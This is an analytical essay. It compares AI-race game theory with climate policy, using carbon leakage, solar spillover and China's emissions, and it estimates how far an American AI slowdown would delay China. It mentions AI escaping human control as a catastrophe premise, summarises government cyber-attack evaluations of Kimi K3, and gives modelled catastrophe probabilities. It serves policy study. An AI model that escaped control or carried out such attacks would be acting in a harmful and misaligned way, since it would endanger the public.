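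Lastly, the rival may see the pause and respond. The games above rule this out because both sides choose at the same time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each advance a technology until they decide to stop for good. The risk of disaster grows as the more advanced company moves ahead, and ends when both have stopped. If each immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, and they always do if each also strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to countries. But governments can restart a programme, and a stop reassures a rival less if everyone knows it can be reversed.

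### The case that AI is a prisoner's dilemma

Many strategists doubt that fear of catastrophe can outweigh the desire for power. Aschenbrenner expected any arms control agreement on AGI to be unstable, because a country could easily break out of it and gain a lasting advantage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the United States and China as players who would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" to the model made the rivalry worse, though adding existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

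Abraham and colleagues state the trade-off exactly. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either speeds up, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a probability x of still coming first, where x is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If being first is worth 10 units more than being second and x is 0.2, the left side is 3. Both countries then keep racing if the shared cost is below 3.

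Here the fear of losing does matter, because B is in the formula, whereas L was absent from q*. This is because Abraham and colleagues compare two speeds and assume that somebody will reach AGI at either one. If both countries slow down, one still wins and the other loses, so each is tempted to improve its odds. If both halt, neither wins as long as the halt lasts. The argument from relative power is therefore stronger against a mutual slowdown than against a mutual halt, even though a slowdown requires less restraint.

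Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further, arguing that no catastrophe is large enough to stop a race once it has begun. In Tan's model, as in the P − S formula above, a disaster that would strike both sides cancels out of the decision. A bigger disaster only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which countries deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off for it. Tan replies that the RAND study describes a choice made before the race starts. In Tan's own model, the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This assumes the response premise, so the model can't be used as evidence for it. Tan also assumes that a country can't make itself safer by waiting, which would be false if a second racer added to the danger.

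*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that pausing is irrational however dangerous superintelligence might be, because whoever builds it first ends the game, so nobody can punish a cheat afterwards, and secret work on it can look just like safety research. Since nobody can estimate the chance of cheating, the essay recommends the choice with the smallest worst-case regret, which it says is building. With the payoffs above, that is right at q = 5%. At q = 20%, however, the worst regret is 0.80 from pausing and 1.00 from building, so the same rule favours a pause. The essay reaches its result by assuming that winning carries no danger, and its author conceded to a commenter that a risk of disaster for the winner would make the prize a lottery. This objection does not address the worry about hidden cheating, which is a matter for verification.

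A more practical doubt is whether leaders believe in the danger. Suppose the American government puts q at 20% and the Chinese government puts it at 5%. China will then build whatever America does, and America's best reply is to build too. Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more, according to the philosophy teacher's essay, but company heads don't sign treaties. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which ignores the possibility of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are shifting, and cite open letters, polls and the government safety institutes set up since 2023. But the institutes cost governments little and don't show that any leader would give up a chance of winning.

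The fact that two countries are racing doesn't prove that racing is in their interest. Mutual building is stable in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, so we can't infer from a race which game the countries are in. They may also have misjudged their interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace compares AI developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside a horse by watching other cities hurry. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that companies in a large enough market will race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

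### Which game is climate policy?

Aschenbrenner supported his doubts about an AI treaty by citing the record of climate treaties, and called climate the easier problem. The usual explanation for that record is free-riding. Suppose cutting emissions costs a country 3 units and prevents 2 units of damage in each of two countries. This creates a prisoner's dilemma. If both cut, each gains 1. If only one cuts, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither cuts, both get 0.

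Unlike restraint in the AI model, cutting emissions alone does some good, because the two countries together are better off by 1 even though the country that cuts is worse off by 1. The loss premise is therefore true here, and the futility premise is false. Cheaper technology can also change the game without a treaty. If it lowers the cost of the cut to 1.5, a country that cuts alone gains 0.5 and should cut whatever the other does.

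In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged the free-rider account. They reviewed quantitative studies, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found little evidence that fear of free-riding had driven national decisions. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did or whether a treaty to prevent free-riding was in force. Aklin and Mildenberger think conflict within countries explains policy better. Limits on emissions hurt some groups, such as coal companies and their workers, and benefit others, such as makers of clean technology, and policy depends on which side has more political power.

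A player in a prisoner's dilemma makes the same choice whatever the other player does, so governments' indifference to what others do doesn't refute the free-rider account. But that choice is to do nothing, and many governments have acted. A defender of the free-rider account can reply that they made only the cuts that were worth making for their domestic benefits alone. Both accounts may then be partly right. Free-riding may keep every country's efforts too low, while domestic conflict decides which countries do more. Byrd, a coal-state senator who was open to a shared sacrifice, fits either account.

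If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, China's climate policy depends on its own coal regions and solar manufacturers, so its government would not change that policy in response to an American emissions cut. The cut would be offset only to the extent that changes in trade and fuel prices raised emissions abroad.

The models of the AI race leave out domestic conflict. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor, and that a party facing an election every four years may not choose what is best for the country in the long run. A government might therefore keep racing even in a stag hunt, because the companies and investors who would lose from a pause have more influence than the people a pause would protect.

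## What other countries emit when one country cuts emissions

An American emissions cut could raise Chinese emissions even if China's climate policy stayed the same, because trade and fuel prices connect the two economies. It could also lower them by making clean technology cheaper or by giving China a policy worth copying. Whether the cut is futile depends on the size of these effects.

### Counting the effect of a cut

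A single formula covers all of them:

change in world emissions = −(own cut) × (1 − leakage + spillover)

Carbon leakage is the offset rate for emissions, meaning the rise in emissions abroad that a cut causes, as a share of the cut. Spillover is the fall in emissions abroad that the cut causes through cheaper technology or copied policy, also as a share of the cut. Suppose a country cuts 100 million tonnes, with leakage of 20% and spillover of 10%. Leakage adds 20 million tonnes to other countries' emissions and spillover removes 10 million, so world emissions fall by 90 million tonnes. The cut is futile only if leakage exceeds spillover by at least 100 percentage points. If spillover exceeds leakage, world emissions fall by more than the country's own cut.

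A partial reduction in emissions still reduces warming, because warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Each additional 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C, whoever emits it, so scientists can express a temperature limit as a budget for future emissions. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the latest annual count by an international network of researchers, puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Cuts made after the world has passed 1.5°C still help, since 1.7°C does less damage than 1.8°C. The 90 million tonnes in the example would prevent about 0.00004°C of warming, which is tiny but proportional to the cut.

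### How a cut can raise emissions abroad

The best-known route is the one Byrd feared. A carbon price raises costs at a steel mill, some of its customers switch to foreign mills that don't pay the price, and over the years investors build new mills abroad. *Climate policy and the 'carbon haven' effect* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) calls the countries with laxer policies "carbon havens". A company can also shift emissions without closing a plant, by buying its most carbon-intensive parts from unregulated suppliers or by giving more work to its own plants abroad. This route matters most for goods that are cheap to ship relative to their value, and not for local services such as buses, whose passengers can't switch to a foreign supplier.

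Fuel prices affect a much larger part of the economy. When one country burns less oil, the world price falls, and other countries burn more. How much more depends on how producers react. Suppose other countries burn a share s of the fuel, and that a 1% fall in its price leads them to burn d% more and leads producers to supply e% less. If the country that made the cut sticks to its new level, then:

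leakage = sd / (sd + e)

With s = 0.8, d = 0.5 and e = 0.8, leakage is 33%. If producers pumped the same amount at any price, e would be zero and leakage would be 100%, because every barrel that one country left unburned would be burned somewhere else. The futility premise is true of a fuel only in that extreme case. In practice, some wells and mines become unprofitable when prices fall, so production falls too.

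Other governments may also cut their emissions less in response. A government that considers only its own country's interests will cut emissions until one more tonne of cuts would cost more than the damage it prevents. If a tonne does less damage when world emissions are lower, a foreign cut makes some of that government's own cuts no longer worth their cost. In a simple model, the cost of the next tonne of cuts rises by c with each tonne already cut, and the damage to its country from the next tonne emitted rises by d with each tonne in the world total. The government then offsets a share d / (c + d) of the foreign cut by cutting less itself, which is 20% if c is four times d. If every tonne does the same damage, d is zero and the government has no reason to cut less.

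In *Global environmental problems* (1991), the economist Michael Hoel studied what happens when a country cuts emissions more than its own interest requires, in the hope of setting a good example. He found that if governments act separately, others emit more in response, but total emissions still fall. If they bargain over a treaty afterwards, total emissions can be higher than if the country had set no example. Suppose two countries would have agreed to cut 50 units each, but one first commits itself to cutting 20 units whether or not the talks succeed. The other now has less to lose if the talks fail, so it can hold out for a better deal, perhaps one in which the first country cuts 55 and the second 40. The total cut falls from 100 to 95. A smaller total cut is most likely when cuts are more expensive in the country that moved first, because the treaty then shifts cuts to where each unit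 costs more.

Hoel's bargaining result is the strongest theoretical argument that a unilateral cut can backfire, but it depends on countries negotiating by trading one cut for another. Under the Paris Agreement each government sets its own target, which leaves much less to trade. The result also assumes that other governments learn nothing new from the cut. Brandt (2013) modelled a country that knows more than others about how harmful the pollution is. In the model, a costly cut is credible evidence of serious harm, so other countries cut more and total emissions fall.

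A foreign government may also respond to changes in its country's income. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) separates a country's response to foreign cuts into free-riding, leakage through trade, and an income effect. If a country's factories earn more because foreign competitors face emissions limits, its people become richer and may demand a cleaner environment. The income effect can work against the other two, so theory alone can't show whether a country will emit more or less when others cut.

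### Estimates of leakage

Most estimates of leakage come from simulations of the world economy. Economists build a model in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market, run it with and without a climate policy in some countries, and compare emissions in the rest. The estimates typically range from 5% to 25%. Branger and Quirion, in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2014), pooled 25 studies to see which assumptions affected the estimates. In those studies, taxes on the carbon content of imports lowered leakage by 6 percentage points, other things being equal. A later review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found that estimates were also lower when the policy covered more of the world's emissions, since that leaves industry fewer places to move.

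Researchers have also looked for leakage from an existing policy, the European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS). Since 2005 it has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for every tonne they emit, and it limits the number of permits. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) calculated how much carbon was emitted in making the goods that Europe traded with other countries. If the permits had driven production abroad, the industries facing higher permit costs should have imported more carbon in these goods or exported less. The study found no evidence of either, using four measures of how strict the policy was. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examined companies operating both inside and outside Europe, which should find it easiest to move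 production, and found little sign that they had shifted emissions abroad.

Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, used official records from 1996 to 2012 to compare French manufacturers regulated under the carbon market with similar unregulated ones. The carbon market led regulated companies to cut their emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable fall in output. The companies achieved this by investing in cleaner production, and there was no evidence that they had outsourced their more polluting activities. Colmer and colleagues concluded that the policy had reduced emissions worldwide.

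But these studies can't show that leakage was zero. A comparison of regulated and unregulated French companies misses leakage through fuel prices, because a slightly lower world oil price affects both groups alike and changes emissions mainly in other countries. The simulations include that route, which is one reason their estimates are higher. They also usually assume a substantial carbon price, whereas Europe's was low for most of the years studied. Europe had a surplus of permits, and factories at risk of moving got many of theirs for free. Permit prices have risen sharply since 2018 and free permits have become scarcer, so the early results may not hold today. A new steelworks also takes years to plan and build, so a study of a policy's first few years would miss it.

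The simulations' results depend on assumptions about how readily buyers switch to foreign goods and how readily producers leave fuel in the ground. Most simulations also hold other governments' policies fixed, so they leave out both the relaxation that Hoel described and the possibility that other governments copy the cuts.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* also reviewed studies of policies already in force, and its findings are less reassuring than the French ones. Some studies found that investment had moved away from regions covered by the European market and China's pilot carbon markets. Others found leakage in the United States, where a state that limits emissions from its own power stations can import electricity from a neighbour that doesn't. Evidence on trade in goods and on shifts within companies was mixed.

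Leakage can come close to 100% under a shared emissions limit. If one EU country closes a coal plant, a power company elsewhere in Europe can use the permits the plant no longer needs, so total European emissions may barely change. The EU agreed in 2018 to cancel some surplus permits, partly to reduce this effect. The draft report that Hagel quoted in 1997 also implied high leakage, but only for six energy-intensive industries. Neither case shows that leakage would be near 100% for an economy-wide cut. Simulations and the European record are both consistent with a rate well below 50%, although nobody has directly measured the part caused by changes in fuel prices.

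### Cheaper technology and copied policy

German solar power is the standard example of spillover. From 2000, Germany guaranteed anyone who fed solar electricity into the grid a fixed price, far above the market price, for 20 years. The country isn't sunny, and the scheme was a very expensive way to cut its emissions. After 2005, some of the cuts may not have reduced total emissions, because each coal plant that ran less freed emissions permits for others to use. Judged only by these cuts, German solar subsidies would be a good example of futile restraint.

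But they made Germany the world's largest market for solar panels for most of a decade, and manufacturers built factories to supply it. Many were in China and at first exported nearly everything they made. As output grew, the companies learned to use less silicon, waste fewer cells and run larger production lines. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Prices did fall by roughly that much between 2010 and 2020, and countries with no interest in climate policy began to buy panels because they were cheap.

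It is uncertain how much of this Germany caused. Growing sales lower the price, but a falling price also increases sales, so the historical pattern doesn't show how much an extra German panel lowered the price. Japanese and American research came earlier, other European countries paid subsidies too, and Chinese banks and local governments lent heavily to manufacturers. Panels would probably have become cheap without Germany, but later. Getting cheap panels even a few years earlier could prevent far more emissions than the German panels did directly. This spillover is well established, but any estimate of its size depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

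A country that cuts its emissions doesn't always make it cheaper for others to do the same. Closing a steelworks, for example, doesn't lower the price of any clean technology. A country is much more likely to reduce emissions abroad if it pays for a technology that is still expensive and could improve with mass production.

Climate policies can also spread between countries. In *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2023) studied when countries adopted carbon taxes or carbon markets. They used a survival model, described in their working paper *The international diffusion of policies for climate change mitigation* (2022), to estimate the chance that a country without a carbon price will adopt one in a given period, and how that chance changes once other countries have one. An adoption raised the probability that a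 neighbouring country would follow by several percentage points on average.

Even a small increase in the chance that others follow can matter a great deal to a small country. Suppose its carbon price cuts its own emissions by 5 million tonnes and raises by 3 percentage points the chance that a large neighbour will adopt one that cuts 300 million. The expected cut abroad is 9 million tonnes, a spillover of 180%. Sunak and Morrison left this out when they argued from their countries' small share of emissions. *Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow*, a summary of the research on climatechange.ie, adds that countries didn't appear to respond mainly by free-riding when another country led, and that the policies seem to spread partly through international organisations.

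This evidence is weaker than the evidence for cheaper solar power. Neighbours often have similar economies and politics, so they may adopt the same policy at about the same time for the same reasons. Linsenmeier and colleagues tried to separate copying from such shared causes, but they had no experiment that randomly varied neighbours' policies. A country can also adopt a carbon price and hardly reduce its emissions if the price is low and has many exemptions.

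### China's emissions in late 2026

China emits 32% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, according to the Global Carbon Project. In 2025 it emitted 29.5% of the world's greenhouse gases and the United States emitted 11.1%, according to EU data reported in *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (Gratton, 2026).

These figures count emissions where they occur, including those from making goods for export. Counting emissions where the goods are consumed lowers China's carbon dioxide total for 2023 by about 11%, according to *China*, an assessment by Climate Action Tracker, a group that rates governments' climate policies. That 11% doesn't measure leakage, since leakage covers only production that moved because of climate policy, and most factories went to China for other reasons, such as lower wages.

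After decades of growth, China's emissions have been roughly flat since March 2024. They fell by an estimated 0.3% in 2025 (Myllyvirta 2026, *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*). Compared with the same periods a year earlier, they rose by 2% in the first quarter of 2026 and fell by 1% in the second (Myllyvirta, *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*). In the third quarter they fell by 3.1%, the largest drop since the Covid lockdowns of 2022, which left emissions for the year to date 0.5% lower (Myllyvirta 2026, *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*). The Global Carbon Project projects a fall of 0.9% for the whole year, though it says emissions grew slowly in the previous two years. In 2017 Trump complained that China could go on raising its emissions for 13 years. The Paris Agreement did allow that, but China's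 emissions seem to have stopped rising after about seven years.

It is too early to be sure that they have peaked. Part of the fall in 2026 came from the conflict with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut oil supplies from the Gulf. Other causes should last longer. In the third quarter, the increase in solar, wind and nuclear generation was more than twice the growth in electricity demand. Electric vehicles made up 67% of car sales in September. Steel and cement output has also been falling as construction declines.

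China is still building many coal plants. It added a record 95 gigawatts in 2025, and developers proposed another 161, according to Patel's *'Rush' for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (2026). The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) found in *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026) that China opened 30 gigawatts of new plants in the first half of 2026 and retired only 2.7. Another 274 gigawatts, equal to 22% of the existing fleet, were planned or under construction. But new permits fell to 8.6 gigawatts, which CREA thought might reflect tighter government control.

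New coal plants raise emissions only if they burn more coal, and Chinese plants now run at about half their capacity. Coal's share of electricity fell to 49.7% in the first half of 2026, its first time below 50%, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China's coal-fired power output share falls below 50 pct for first time* (2026). But the plants also displace clean power. Coal generators are expected to sign annual contracts covering 60% to 70% of the electricity they delivered the year before, which leaves less room on the grid for wind and solar. CREA estimates that China wasted 360 terawatt-hours of wind and solar power in those six months. Using it would have covered all the growth in demand and allowed coal generation to fall, but coal generation rose by 3.4%.

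China aims to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. Carbon Brief's *What does China's new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate action?* compares this target with China's 2021 pledge, which promised a peak before 2030 and carbon neutrality before 2060 but set no level for total emissions in between. Climate Action Tracker calculates that meeting the new target would mean emitting 14.4 billion tonnes in 2035, compared with 15.6 billion in 2025, and projects 12.0 to 14.9 billion under existing policies. China could therefore beat its target easily or narrowly miss it, depending mainly on how fast clean power replaces coal. The group rates the country's policies and targets as "highly insufficient" for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

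### How much of China's record depends on other countries

The coal expansion has mainly domestic causes, which don't depend on emissions cuts in Europe or America. It began with a surge of approvals after power shortages in 2021 caused blackouts and factory shutdowns in about 20 provinces, according to changemakr.asia's *China's coal power rebounds as record clean energy goes to waste*. The government then began paying coal plants to stay available as backup, at a cost of more than 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) in 2024. CREA and Global Energy Monitor, the groups whose figures Patel reports, think developers also rushed to get projects approved before climate rules tightened.

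China's pledges don't follow American restraint closely either. It announced its first target for peak emissions jointly with the United States in 2014, which suggests that diplomacy had some influence. But Xi promised carbon neutrality in September 2020, when the United States was about to leave the Paris Agreement, and announced the 2035 target in September 2025, after Trump had ordered a second withdrawal. A government that free-rides on foreign cuts should promise less when others cut and more when they stop, while one that copies other countries should do the reverse. Three announcements are too few to show which tendency is stronger, and pledges are weaker evidence than power stations because they are easier to change. But they still count against the idea that China sets its climate policy mainly in response to American policy.

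If that is right, the response premise is roughly true of China's climate policy, and the relaxation that Hoel described would be close to zero there. Leakage through markets would remain. During the oil shock of 2026, China's oil use fell by 9% in the second quarter as supplies shrank and drivers switched to electric vehicles and public transport. If scarce and expensive oil lowers Chinese consumption, cheaper oil after an American cut should raise it somewhat. The effect will weaken as electric vehicles spread, because they don't use petrol. It is already weaker for coal, since China mines most of its own.

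Foreign climate policy has probably influenced China most through the solar industry. When European governments reduced their subsidies after 2010, Chinese manufacturers lost much of their market, and Beijing introduced a national solar subsidy in 2011. Germany had helped to create an industry that China then had a reason to support at home, rather than persuading China to restrain itself. China now makes about 85% of the world's solar panels, and the clean technology it exports in 2026 is on track to cut other countries' emissions by 450 million tonnes that year, according to a CREA analysis reported in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 29 October 2026* (2026). That is about 2% of emissions outside China, though the estimate depends on how much fossil fuel the equipment displaces.

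## How an American AI slowdown would affect China's progress

If a single AI system could escape human control or help a small group design a pathogen, the futility premise is about when the first such system is built anywhere. The premise holds if an American slowdown would barely change that date, because China would build one about as soon as the United States would have without the slowdown.

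### A first-arrival model

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows what the claim depends on:

delay gained = the smaller of d and (L + p × d)

Here d is the number of months the United States delays reaching the dangerous capability, and L is its lead over China in months. The pass-through, p, is the share of the American delay that also delays China. Without a slowdown, American companies reach the capability at month 0 and Chinese companies at month L. With a slowdown, American companies reach it at month d and Chinese companies at month L + pd. The danger begins when either country's companies first reach it.

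Suppose American companies lead China by nine months. A six-month American delay gains the full six months, because American companies still arrive first. A twelve-month delay gains only nine months if China doesn't slow down at all (p = 0), because China then arrives first. If China slows down by half as much as the United States (p = 0.5), the delay gains all twelve months, because China arrives six months late, at month 15.

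| American delay | p = −0.25 | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 months | 6 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 18 months | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 24 months | 3 | 9 | 15 | 21 |

The longest delay that is fully effective is L / (1 − p), which is nine months if p is zero and 18 if p is 0.5. Under the response premise, p is zero, but a slowdown can still gain time, up to the full length of the lead. A slowdown is futile only if the lead is also close to zero, or if p is negative because China speeds up when it sees a chance to overtake. In the first column, a long American delay gains less time than a short one.

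The formula treats p as fixed, but p probably rises the longer the slowdown lasts. At first, Chinese developers can keep learning from what American companies have already released, and they would feel the lack of newer American models only later. The formula also assumes that every American company slows down. If only one does, its closest rival is probably another American company a few months behind.

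### How far ahead American models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of AI capability, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage Amodei wrote in November, which says that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models".

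The estimate of seven months predates Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month gap, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier, scored 163. Epoch AI also found that an eight-point gap between open and closed models in 2026 corresponded to about four months. At that rate, the five-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 would be two or three months.

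Tests of one dangerous skill gave a different result. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the most capable American models to step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, and Kimi K3 used none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and even the best American models completed it in only six or seven. A model can therefore sometimes succeed at a task well before its average performance catches up with that of the leading models.

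These tests were preliminary and gave no estimate of the gap in months. According to The Decoder, the British institute had earlier put open models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, a record low. A percentage can't be used as L because it doesn't show how long the difference would take to close.

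A lead of four to eight months fits most of this evidence, though the figure for general ability in July was lower and the one for cyberattacks was probably higher. CAISI compares released models, so the real lead is longer if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. A twelve-month American delay is fully effective if p is at least 0.33 with an eight-month lead, or at least 0.67 with a four-month lead.

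### How much Chinese developers depend on American work

Chinese developers can use American chips, American research and the answers American models give, and their use of the answers is the most disputed. In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. They warned that relying too much on the method could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including this paper, found that the practice had spread from universities into industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

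In September 2026, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. That month, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Anthropic had earlier attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges to four Chinese companies, most of them to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The American policy group SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* collects these figures and notes that they are Anthropic's own counts. It also reports that the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. If that is accurate, MiniMax valued answers from the newest American model much more than those from slightly older ones, and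 a later release would have put it at some disadvantage.

American officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

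By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, and the effect on Chinese companies is better evidence than either side's opinion. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter blamed the new safeguards in part, and another source said they had slowed Moonshot too. So Chinese progress depends on American output to some extent. But the delays known so far are short, the sources are anonymous, and American limits on computing power arrived in the same month. Moonshot also found a partial substitute by distilling models from Google and Meta, so an American slowdown that left out those two companies would slow China less than one that included them.

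There is also good evidence that Chinese companies make progress of their own. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), though Moonshot chose the tests and published the results itself. Distillation alone would not easily explain how a model could outperform the ones it was trained to copy. It may help explain Kimi K3's weaknesses, as The Decoder suggests of its cyber results. One possible reason is that safeguards on the public versions of American models block much cyber work, which leaves fewer answers to copy.

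Research also flows in both directions. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress on its own, notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques now central to American models. It still argues that slowing American models might be nearly as effective as a global agreement, because so much Chinese progress follows American releases. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's ability derives from American ones, which nobody has done. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineering gains are real and that benchmark scores can't separate them from the effects of distillation.

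Even that share would not equal the pass-through. A company that now gets answers cheaply from Claude could pay experts to write them instead, so losing Claude might raise its costs more than it delayed its models. The effect also depends on the type of slowdown. If American companies kept developing at full speed but released their models later, Chinese developers would have less to copy, but the dangerous capability would exist in an American laboratory just as early. If American companies slowed their research but kept releases on schedule by drawing on a stock of finished models, China would lose nothing at first.

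Access to chips affects the size of America's lead over China more than it affects how much an American slowdown would slow China. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to supply Chinese AI companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot, which rents such chips abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai already runs part of its own data centre on Chinese chips.

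An American slowdown could even help Chinese developers through the chip market, much as a country that uses less oil lowers its price for everyone else. If American companies needed less computing power, data centres would want to sell it to others. The reverse happened recently when Washington restricted Chinese customers. Data centres in Asia approached American customers, and the hourly rent for a leading Nvidia chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. The licences limit how much computing power Chinese companies could buy, so a slowdown would help them less if the export controls stayed in place.

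The evidence therefore puts p above zero and below one for a slowdown of a year or so, but does not narrow it much further.

### A leader and a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, replaces the fixed pass-through with an account of how a follower advances. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives it two sources of progress:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. It closes a share δ of the gap each month, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and stops when the two are level.

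Suppose China is six steps behind the United States and advances one step a month, with 0.2 of a step coming from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the United States halts, China at first continues at full speed. After six months it is about 1.9 steps behind and has slowed to 0.45 steps a month, and it catches up after about 12 months. If all its progress had come from its own research, it would have caught up in six months. For a dangerous capability just beyond the point at which the leader stopped, this result matches the first-arrival formula with a lead of six months and p = 0.5.

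Gan's full model adds growing computing power and AI systems that speed up AI research. It assumes, based on figures from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, that the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. For both to hold, the follower would have to get 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Because the 81% is derived from these assumptions, it isn't evidence of how much of their progress Chinese companies get from American ones. In a simpler version, a four-month lead implies 94% and an eight-month lead 58%. If the follower instead had as much computing power as the leader and no diffusion, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months.

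A leader that slows down without halting stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, that speed is only 13% of the leader's full pace at the same level of capability, and the leader can sustain it with less than 1% of its computing power. The leader could therefore slow down a great deal, but its lead would still shrink, leaving less time to react if China speeds up.

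In one of Gan's examples, the leader halts for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower overtakes the halted leader, but the leader restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. It does so at month 39.6, compared with month 18 at full speed. The 36-month pause therefore delays this AI by only about 22 months, because the leader's computing power keeps growing while its research is halted. A pause can thus achieve less than its length suggests, even if no rival gets there first.

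Gan also estimated the chance of a catastrophe under different American policies. The estimates depend on whether the first country to build top-expert AI then makes the other's programme safe, for example by stopping it.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe if both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
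| Pauses for 12 months and moves research computing to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits research to 5% of computing and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Makes its researchers use older models | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

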